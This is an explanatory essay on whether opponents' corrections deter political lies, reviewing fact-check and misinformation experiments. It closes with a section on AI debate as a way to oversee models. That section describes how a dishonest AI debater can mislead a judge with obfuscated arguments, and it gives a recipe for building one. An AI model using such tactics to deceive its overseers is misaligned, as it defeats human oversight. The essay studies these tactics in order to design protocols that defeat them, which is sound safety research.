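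Some of this drop would probably have happened without the fact-check. The researchers chose MPs who had just made an error, and people tend to do better after an unusually bad week. MPs who were in the draw but weren't picked also improved, though less than half as much. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared only MPs in the same weekly draw, the drop was 0.27 statements a week. Ten politicians is a small group, but a pilot and an observational study gave similar results. Across all three datasets, Pagella Politica checked 20 of 86 politicians.

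The estimated change in the number of correct statements the MPs made was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 a week to a rise of about 0.5. They had been making only 1.07 correct statements a week, so the study could have missed a large change in either direction.

The fact-checked politicians made about 6.5 fewer statements a week, down from an average of 52, although this estimate is less certain than the one for incorrect statements. A larger share of their statements was also unverifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that politicians respond to fact-checks by using more ambiguous language to avoid scrutiny.

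The shift towards ambiguity looks small, however. By the paper's averages, about 3.3% of the chosen MPs' statements were verifiable before the fact-checks and about 2.9% afterwards. The MPs also made fewer unverifiable statements, because they were speaking less. The evidence that they kept quiet is stronger than the evidence that they replaced false claims with vague ones.

About 96% of the politicians' statements in the three datasets could not be checked to begin with, so a rival would have had nothing in them to refute. Only 2,257 of the 62,918 statements were verifiable, and 448 of those were incorrect. Mattozzi and colleagues note that voters may still gain if politicians replace false claims with vague ones, provided the vague ones persuade voters less. But voters cannot hold politicians to account unless politicians make claims that someone can check.

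It is unclear why the fact-checks worked. MPs from the same party as a chosen MP did not change their behaviour, which suggests that a reminder about fact-checking was not enough. The chosen MPs also had little reason to expect another fact-check soon, because Pagella Politica rarely checks the same mid-ranking politician twice in a short period. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that each additional negative fact-check does more damage than the last. In their data, chosen MPs who had received a negative fact-check in the previous year responded more strongly than the other chosen MPs. But only two of the ten had received one, so this is weak evidence.

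Nyhan and Reifler had earlier tested a warning instead of a fact-check. They sent one group of their 1,169 legislators three letters explaining that politicians could lose votes and damage their reputations if fact-checkers exposed their false statements. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's harshest rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third group received nothing.

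Five of the legislators who were sent the warning (1.3%) later received a poor PolitiFact rating or had a claim questioned in the press, compared with 22 of the others (2.8%). The relative difference is large, but it depends on only 27 people. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

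The experiment counted public criticism, which legislators can avoid by being more accurate or by making fewer claims that anyone can check. The letters did not reduce the legislators' press coverage or the size of their websites, so there was no sign that they said less overall. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledged that the legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims, which the experiment could not measure. The Italian study did count such claims, and its results make this plausible.

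In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, a small fine made experts much more honest, but they could say only "a" or "b". Politicians have more ways to avoid a penalty. Both studies of politicians also involved independent fact-checkers, and a rival's accusation may worry a politician less because voters know the rival wants to win.

### When the accused could say nothing

A politician facing a true accusation can stay silent, apologise, deny it or call the report misinformation. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of falsely claiming misinformation the "liar's dividend".

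Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They used real stories about four former politicians, two from each party, who had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read a story or, in two experiments, watched a video of the remarks. In four experiments, some participants then learned that the politician had not responded. Others saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

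When participants had read about the remarks, both versions raised support for the politician compared with silence, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

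A separate experiment compared the uncertainty version of the misinformation claim with an apology and with a plain denial. The misinformation claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced slightly more than the plain denial, but that difference was not statistically significant. Much of the dividend may therefore come from denying the story at all, which politicians did long before fake news became a concern.

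Politicians gained little from claiming that a real video was fake. Schiff and colleagues compared this claim with silence four times and found no significant gain in support in three of the comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, a version of the claim that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Partisan feeling may have been stronger then, just after an election, and participants had heard more about faked videos than those in the first experiment, in February 2021. Convincing fake video has since become much easier to make, so people may now be more willing to believe a politician who says that a real video is fake.

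It is less clear whether the false denials changed what people believed about the remarks. The last experiment used a direct question about whether the politician had said the words. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of participants believed the politician had said them, compared with about 36% when the politician called the story misinformation. Earlier experiments, which used a looser question about whether people believed the story, found no significant difference. Some participants may have accepted that the story was true but liked seeing the politician fight back.

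These results complicate the advice to treat silence as a bad sign, which came from models in which parties cannot lie. If they can lie, suspicion of silence also gives a guilty politician a reason to deny the story. An innocent politician would presumably deny it too. Schiff and colleagues studied only true stories, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether people would have believed an honest denial more than a false one.

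How well a denial works also depends on whether someone rebuts it. In one experiment, a politician's false claim that a story was misinformation raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was borderline significant. The gain disappeared among participants who also saw a fact-check rejecting the claim. But they saw the fact-check straight after the denial, whereas in a campaign many voters would hear the denial and miss the reply.

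## Do partisans accept corrections from the other side?

A rival's correction helps only if people who believed the false claim change their minds when they hear it. How much people change their minds is easier to study than a rival's silence, because an experimenter can choose who sees the correction. For much of the 2010s, the best-known finding was that a correction could backfire and make partisans believe the falsehood more strongly.

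### The backfire effect and its replications

That finding came from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a mock news article in which a prominent politician made a dubious claim about a subject such as the war in Iraq or stem cell research. Some of the articles also contained a passage debunking the claim. In two of the experiments, the passage increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it, but in the other three it did not.

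Nyhan and Reifler (2010) concluded only that corrections in news reports can fail to reduce false beliefs, and that they sometimes strengthen those beliefs among the people most likely to hold them. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan complained that others had taken the 2010 paper to mean that all corrections do harm, or that such backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive.

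Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on a much larger scale and found no backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that Wood and Porter used the same kind of material as the original study, so a change of subject cannot easily explain the different result. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no backfire in three more experiments, even where theory made it likely. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to test a correction of a false claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made both Trump's supporters and his opponents more accurate. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare.

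*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) gives the best measure of how well corrections work during a campaign. The team, which included Wood and Porter, ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 American election. They tested 21 widely shared falsehoods, on average thirteen days after each first appeared online. For each falsehood, some participants saw nothing, some saw only the falsehood, and some saw it followed by PolitiFact's fact-check. The team scored their answers from 0 (certain the claim was false) to 100 (certain it was true).

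Seeing the falsehood raised the average score by 4.3 points, and the fact-check lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both therefore ended up about six points more accurate than people who saw neither. About two thirds of that advantage, or roughly four points, remained a week later. In the two experiments with a third survey, half of the advantage remained after more than two weeks. None of the fact-checks backfired.

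Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to corrections of falsehoods that suited Republicans, but Democrats changed their minds more than Republicans did when the falsehood suited Democrats. These results do not fit the simple account that partisans protect their own side's claims. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have trusted PolitiFact more, or that Republicans may have already seen their own side's falsehoods more often, which would have made those beliefs harder to change.

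People do not seem to forget unwelcome corrections faster than welcome ones. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, gave people facts for or against President Obama's health-care law and questioned them again about 80 and 160 days later. Most of the effect had faded by then, but the effect of facts that favoured the other party lasted at least as well as that of facts that favoured the reader's own. The effects of more intensive teaching may last longer. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a long factual training succeeded on a subject where brief corrections had mostly failed.

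False beliefs survive partly because people forget corrections. Nyhan argues that they also survive because people hear a correction once or twice, while politicians and media on their own side keep repeating the falsehood. In April 2011, Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

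Many people never see the correction. Nyhan cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 election, in which only 3% of people who read an article on an untrustworthy website that a fact-checker had debunked also read the fact-check. If a fact-check lowers its readers' belief by ten points but reaches only 3% of the people who saw the falsehood, average belief in that audience falls by 0.3 points.

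### When an opponent makes the correction

PolitiFact is not a rival candidate, so its success tells us little about whether a correction from the mayor's opponent would work. In a 2023 paper, Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues studied corrections from political opponents. Across three experiments, 1,217 participants rated how much they believed a misleading tweet, saw another tweet correcting it, and then rated the first tweet again.

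According to Nieman Lab, belief fell by an average of 3.7 points out of 100 when the tweets came from famous politicians, 9.3 when they came from obscure party figures, and 5.9 when they came from ordinary Twitter users. But corrections from the other party were 52% more likely to backfire, and 93% more likely in the experiment with famous politicians.

Reinero and colleagues also found that partisanship affected belief five times as much as corrections did. Partisanship here refers to the party of the person who made the false claim, not the person who corrected it. Annie Duke, a co-author of the paper, explains in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that people believed a claim much more if someone from their own party had made it, and that a correction closed only a small part of the gap.

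"Backfire" also means something different in this paper. Nyhan and Reifler compared the average belief of students who saw a correction with that of students who did not. Reinero and colleagues counted individuals whose belief went up between the first rating and the second, which happened about a quarter of the time. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of those increases would have happened without a correction. A control group that rated the tweet twice without seeing a correction would have shown how many, but Nieman Lab's account does not mention one.

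Random changes could even explain why opponents' corrections seemed to backfire more often. Suppose a correction lowers belief by an average of nine points when it comes from someone's own side and six when it comes from the other side, and each person's change varies randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of ten points. Then 18% of people will give a higher rating after a correction from their own side, and 27% after one from the other side. Apparent backfires would be about 50% more common with opponents because their corrections are a little less persuasive, even though nobody has hardened their view in response to a correction.

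In the experiment with famous politicians, every correction came from the opposite party to the false claim. A Democrat who saw a Republican's correction was therefore always seeing a Democrat's claim corrected, so the 93% figure combines distrust of the corrector with loyalty to the person corrected. Real campaigns combine them too, so the figure may fairly describe what candidates face, but it does not isolate the effect of the corrector's identity.

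Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, found much less evidence that the source matters. During the 2017 British election campaign, they asked people whether migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Most participants then read a fact-check explaining that migration cost the service far less than rising wages and new treatments did. Some thought it came from an independent organisation, others from the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. A control group answered the question again without reading the fact-check. The analysis covered 1,841 people.

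On a five-point scale, the independent fact-check improved beliefs by 0.19 points, the *Guardian*'s by 0.28 and the *Telegraph*'s by 0.30. These gains were 5% to 8% of the scale, similar to the American ones, and the differences between sources were not statistically significant. None of the gains remained when the researchers questioned people again, on average 16 days later.

The one exception was people who had voted to leave the European Union. They tended to resist the fact-check when they thought it came from the *Guardian*, which had mostly supported staying, but they accepted the same text from the other two sources. Horvath and colleagues looked at several groups of voters, so a single exception could be due to chance. But this is where one would most expect resistance, because the claim being checked suited Leave voters and the *Guardian* was on the other side.

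*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with openly partisan fact-checkers. The researchers told 216 Americans about either a liberal-leaning "Blue Fact-Checker", which often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, or a conservative-leaning "Red" one, which often did the same to liberal politicians' statements. A third group saw no fact-checker. Participants then rated the accuracy of headlines on a seven-point scale, with the fact-checker's warnings attached to the false ones. False headlines that suited the reader's own side scored 4.24 without a warning, 2.64 with a warning from the reader's own side, and 2.81 with one from the other side. The difference between the scores with the two warnings was not statistically significant.

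The drop is large, partly because participants gave their ratings while they could see the warning. Some may have taken "false" as the answer the researchers wanted. With about 70 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the source.

Corrections worked on average in all of these studies, whoever made them, so the studies disagree less than they seem to. The remaining difference may come from who made the corrections. A politician gains directly when people stop believing an opponent, while a newspaper or fact-checker, even a partisan one, also has a reputation for accuracy to protect. The British participants also read an explanation with a graph, which gave them something to judge besides the source. In the Milgrom and Roberts model, a party's motives don't matter once it has proved its point. But none of these experiments varied both the source and the strength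 of its evidence, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Trust in the source may matter more than party. Van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2024) found in *When are Fact-Checks Effective* that fact-checks worked across 16 European countries. They compared independent organisations with public broadcasters and found that the source made a difference, especially in combination with how much people trusted it.

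### Politicians who contradict their own side

Adam Berinsky's first experiment on the "death panel" rumour, in May 2010, compared corrections from politicians of both parties. Everyone who saw a correction read facts from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. Some also read a quotation rejecting the rumour, from either a Democratic congressman who supported the health-care law or a Republican senator whose party was benefiting from the rumour. The table gives the results that Cooperman reports for the 876 participants who were paying attention.

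| What participants read | Rejected the rumour | Accepted it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 17% | 36% |
| Rumour and non-partisan facts | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Rumour, facts and Democrat's quotation | 60% | 17% | 24% |
| Rumour, facts and Republican's quotation | 69% | 15% | 16% |

The Republican's quotation raised the share of people who rejected the rumour by nine points, while the Democrat's did not raise it at all. Almost all of that gain came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. The share who accepted the rumour was about the same in every group that had read it. The nine-point difference between the two politicians is not statistically significant, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence that corrections work better when they come from an unlikely source. A week later, the share rejecting the rumour among people who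 had read the Republican's quotation had fallen by ten points and no longer differed significantly from the share in the other groups.

We have good reason to expect such an advantage, because a listener who hears someone dispute a claim should ask how much more likely that person would be to dispute it if it were false than if it were true. Suppose the mayor's claim about burglaries is as likely to be false as true. Her opponent wants her to lose, so he would dispute it 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true. When he disputes it, the chance that it is false rises only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

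Now suppose a councillor from the mayor's own party disputes the claim. He would rather not embarrass her, so he would do this only 20% of the time if the claim were false and 1% if it were true. When he does, the chance that the claim is false is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. His statement is stronger evidence than the opponent's because he would almost never dispute a true claim, even if he is no more honest or better informed than the opponent.

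On this account, people who barely react to a rival's accusation may be reasoning well. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly argues that people who only want the truth may still trust their own party more, because they think its members are more likely to be right. The Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* (2025) reports four experiments in which Greta Arancia Sanna and David Lagnado found that people weigh both a false claim and its retraction by how reliable the sources are. But a supporter who considers only the opponent's motives will also dismiss him when the police figures support what he says.

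Surprise may also help by making people pay attention. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) reports two experiments in which readers thought harder about a political story, and rejected more false statements, when it contradicted what they expected from the outlet. Lee and colleagues also found a sign of the unlikely-source effect. Conservatives rated false headlines that suited liberals at 2.45 without a warning and at 1.73 when the liberal fact-checker had flagged them. The conservative fact-checker's warning had no significant effect on their ratings of the same headlines.

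In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues told people that corrections of Trump's statements came from Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan source, and the source made little difference. However, the study took place before the 2016 election, when Trump still divided his own party. A Republican who corrected him then might have supported one of his rivals in the party, so listeners had less reason to think the correction went against the speaker's own interests.

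The drawback of statements against interest is that they are rare. If the mayor's claim is false, her opponent will say so 90% of the time and the councillor only 20%. Birdwatch users seldom flagged falsehoods that favoured their own side, and a politician who corrects a colleague risks much more than they did. A system that depends on opposed interests will mostly produce corrections from opponents, which are less convincing.

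### How much hostility costs

Rivals also tend to insult each other, and people who feel attacked may stop listening to evidence they would otherwise accept. Kim tested this in a second experiment, with 4,506 Americans. Half of those who leaned towards a party first wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their party. The other half wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party, which made them more hostile to their opponents. The change was about half as large as the growth in partisan hostility in the United States over three decades.

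Participants then read a message that used evidence to argue that the health-care law was either raising or controlling costs, or an unrelated message about Greek debt. Some messages were civil, while others made the same points but added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim counted the context as hostile if participants had written about disliking the other party, read an insulting message, or both.

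| Effect on support for the law, in the direction of the evidence | Calm context | Hostile context |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that favoured the reader's party | 4 points | 7 points |
| Evidence that favoured the other party | 6 points | 3 points |

Hostility therefore halved what people learned from the other side's evidence. They did not move against the evidence on average, so this is not backfire. But hostility also made them more receptive to evidence that suited them, so Democrats and Republicans who read the same message ended up about five points further apart, whereas in the calm context they had moved slightly closer together.

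Earlier studies had struggled to show why partisans reject evidence. Someone who dismisses an opponent's facts may be protecting their party, or may have read other things that make those facts look doubtful. Kim assigned hostility at random, so the calm and hostile groups had the same knowledge and values on average. The difference between the groups must therefore come from the hostility.

The calm group may not be a natural baseline, because its members had just criticised their own party. But Kim's earlier experiment, which had no writing task, also found that partisans accepted evidence from both directions. A more important limit is that Kim tested arguments about one policy, not corrections of a particular politician's lie. The loss could be greater there, because a candidate can hardly accuse an opponent of lying without giving offence.

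Very clear evidence may still persuade partisans. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, studied the "Partygate" scandal over gatherings in Downing Street that broke Britain's Covid rules. A video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after it. Even among supporters of the governing party, those who answered afterwards rated the government's performance lower. They could watch the video themselves instead of relying on the opposition's word.

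### Believing the correction and keeping the politician

A supporter can accept that a politician said something false and still support them. In an experiment in November 2015, Swire and colleagues showed 1,776 people four false and four true statements by Trump, then corrected the false ones and confirmed the true ones. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after the corrections but did not change how they planned to vote.

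Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) found the same pattern when they studied corrections of Trump's claim about crime. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate but did not detectably change their feelings towards him. In France, Barrera, Guriev, Henry and Zhuravskaya (2020) found that fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's claims about immigration improved voters' knowledge but not their opinion of her. In experiments by Coppock and colleagues, a fact-check that lowered belief by 10.5 points changed feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point out of 100.

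Voters can accept a correction and still support the same politician without being irrational. One false statement is a small part of what they know about a famous politician, and someone who agrees with Trump about taxes may not think a mistake about crime is a reason to vote for Hillary Clinton. Nyhan's review also describes people who accept a fact but interpret it to suit their party, for instance by blaming somebody else for it. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports that fact-checks changed people's beliefs more readily than their trust in the source. If people still trust the politician, they will find the next false claim about as believable as the last.

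Fact-checks do more damage to politicians whom voters don't know well. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) reports three studies of fact-checks on false claims about abortion. The fact-checks made people more accurate and lowered their opinion of the politicians who made the claims, but did not change their views on abortion policy. In the third study, the penalty depended on how familiar participants already were with the politician, and Ausubel and colleagues conclude that famous politicians don't suffer it.

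*Fact‐checking election‐campaign misinformation* supports this with a simulated election between fictional candidates in an unfamiliar country. Its 406 participants liked the candidates much less after a fact-check and gave them far fewer votes. But these voters had no party loyalties and little else to judge the candidates by, so the penalty in a real election would probably be smaller. *Asymmetric Accountability*, a survey experiment with 4,207 Americans, found that strong feelings about the parties reduce the penalty for falsehoods.

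A correction may also lower people's opinion of whoever makes it. *Doubt the Messenger* found that people thought less of the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado after it reached a verdict they disliked than after one they welcomed. This gives politicians some protection even when they are wrong. The extremism researcher J.M. Berger argues that extremists protect their followers from corrections by portraying neutral news outlets as part of a hostile group. If this tactic works, followers will find a neutral fact-checker about as persuasive as a rival.

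This affects whether the mayor has a reason to tell the truth. The chance of correction needed to deter her depends on how much exposure would hurt her compared with how much the lie could help her. If she is new to politics and exposure would hurt her three times as much as the lie could help, a 25% chance is enough. If she is so well known that exposure would hurt her only a tenth as much as the lie could help, the chance has to exceed 91%. In that case, a correction that people believe would still take away what she would have gained from the lie, but it would do her little further harm.

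Coppock and colleagues found that the falsehoods themselves also moved feelings towards politicians by less than a quarter of a point, so a single lie may win a well-known politician few new supporters. It can still bring attention or please existing supporters, and even a small gain is worth having if the penalty is close to nothing. But an average can hide lost support among the few undecided voters who settle a close race.

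Familiarity may also help explain the encouraging results of the field experiments on deterrence. Mattozzi and colleagues sent fact-checks to mid-ranking Italian MPs, and Nyhan and Reifler sent warning letters to American state legislators. Most voters know little about either group, so these politicians had more to lose from one bad report than a president or party leader would.

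## Under what assumptions does honesty win in AI debate?

A well-known politician may lose very little when a rival exposes a lie. But the designers of an AI debate can set the penalty themselves, because training rewards the winning model at the expense of the loser. If an honest debater can beat a dishonest one, both models have a reason to be honest. Since 2018, computer scientists have tried to prove when an honest debater can win. They assume that the judge, unlike the one in the economists' simplest models, can check only a small step of an argument.

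Papers in this field usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice makes a claim, and Bob disputes it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one small step

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual mathematical standard for a practical program. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice can show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob can reply, and Alice can reply to him, it can settle even harder questions.

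They proved that if the debate can run for a polynomial number of turns and both debaters play perfectly, a suitable judge of this kind can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't test a million. So Alice must say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range would add only one more round. If Alice had given the true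 total, she could have given true figures in every round, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

The judge in this example only does a little arithmetic and tests one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate a judge has to read in general. In one of the paper's protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob gives the number of a step that does not follow from the values it depends on. The judge then checks that step. If the computation has 1,000 simple steps, she reads about 13 bits, ten for the number of the step and three for the values. If it has a trillion, she reads about 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits she needs to read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length.

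Judging can therefore take very little work even when the argument is enormous. But these results put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-number example, Bob can count the primes in any range, so he always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether judging still takes so little work when the debaters' computing power is limited.

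### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error 1% of the time. If Bob can name the wrong step, the judge needs to check only that one. But Bob may know only that one of the steps is wrong, perhaps because he can show in another way that the conclusion is false. Then he can't tell the judge where to look, and her chance of finding the error is still 1%.

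The 1,000 steps stand for an argument too long for either debater to search, since a model could easily check 1,000. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). They encountered it in debates between people arguing for opposite answers to physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

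Dishonest debaters at first had many ways to mislead the judge, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent ask one of the debater's teammates, who had not seen the later part of the debate, what the word meant. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the model instead. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples but did not measure how often such arguments won.

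They also gave a recipe for building one. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but Bob can't tell which without working out whether A is true. Alice divides both claims in a similar way and keeps going. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and she doesn't know which one either.

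Making the debaters equally capable therefore doesn't solve the problem, because building such an argument is much easier than finding its flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factors below some point and none above it. To say which claim is false, Bob would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and there is no known fast way to find out. Giving both debaters more computing power would not help much, because Alice could pick a larger number.

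The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. She also can't just believe Bob when he says there is a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

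Expertise may not help Bob either. Experts often know an answer from long experience, and a step-by-step explanation for a layperson may not resemble how they reached it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Later researchers have tried to make debate work for both kinds of argument.

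### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments short enough to search. One debater writes out every step, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with little more computation than the argument requires, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

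In the 1,000-step example, Bob finds the incorrect step by predicting what the judge would say about each one, so she needs to look only at that step.

Human judges often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because she thinks its method is flawed. She must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes that figure, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The right side wins such a debate at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. Small errors in the percentages can add up over a long argument, so the judge needs more human ratings when the conclusion is sensitive to them.

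These guarantees hold only if Alice can write down a complete argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. If she had written a large computer program, for instance, she would have to explain how and why every part works. This requirement gives up much of what made the original proposal attractive. In the prime-number example, Alice never had to list every prime, only to answer questions about smaller and smaller ranges.

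The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately at every step. The proofs treat human judgements as the standard of truth, apart from random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some questions.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

If Alice can't write out the whole argument, the debaters have to divide it into parts and examine only some of them, and the obfuscated argument problem returns. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the flaw.

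In each round, Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates conflict with his later estimates or with the human judgement, if she correctly predicted the direction of his error. She also earns a reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is more likely to be right.

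With the 1,000-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice picks a step, which is almost certainly sound, and the judge confirms that it is. Bob's estimate was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing. Under the earlier rules, she won if Bob couldn't find the flaw in her argument, but now she has to find a flaw in his estimates.

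But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps are right and he gives each a 99.9% chance, he is again off by only a tenth of a percentage point on any step Alice picks, yet he has implied that her conclusion is false. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion would rarely change if each part had a small chance of being wrong.

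For example, suppose 600 out of 900 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If the errors were equally likely to be in any of them, each would have at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Bob can't hide doubts that large by adjusting each estimate slightly.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe, because a dishonest Alice can't win with an unstable argument either. But it is a large restriction, because a mathematical proof can fail at a single step. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some important questions fit neither category. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had used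 laws and contracts as their main example, and noted that misplaced commas in them have cost companies and governments millions.

The guarantee that Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice is also an average over many questions, so she may still get away with a false answer on some of them. Bob's best strategy depends on hers. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for him, but constructing it the way the proof does requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could do it in practice. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

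The bound on Bob's computation also grows with q, the number of parts Alice divides a claim into in each round. It contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is about a billion for ten parts, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are coauthors of the revised version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument, which the three designed with Jonah Brown-Cohen. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those parts, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with more weight on the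 parts that matter more, and the debate continues there.

In simple cases, the sensitivity is one divided by the chance that a random check would catch Alice if she had told as few lies as possible. The table gives three examples.

| What Alice claims | Fewest false parts that would overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false part | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps of an argument are right | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
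| A majority of 99 papers support a theory, because 50 do | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| A majority of 99 papers support a theory, because 66 do | 17 | 26% | About 4 |

Suppose the limit is 4, and Alice divides a false claim, then one of its parts, then a part of that part. She has to lie somewhere at each level, and Bob's random choice finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. He therefore catches her in at least one debate in 64, without needing to know which parts are false. If they repeat the debate 300 times, he will catch her about 99% of the time. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

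An honest Alice with a robust enough argument always wins. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy under this protocol, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. But Alice must be able to answer every part correctly, and catching a dishonest Alice takes many debates if the argument is deep or the limit on sensitivity is high.

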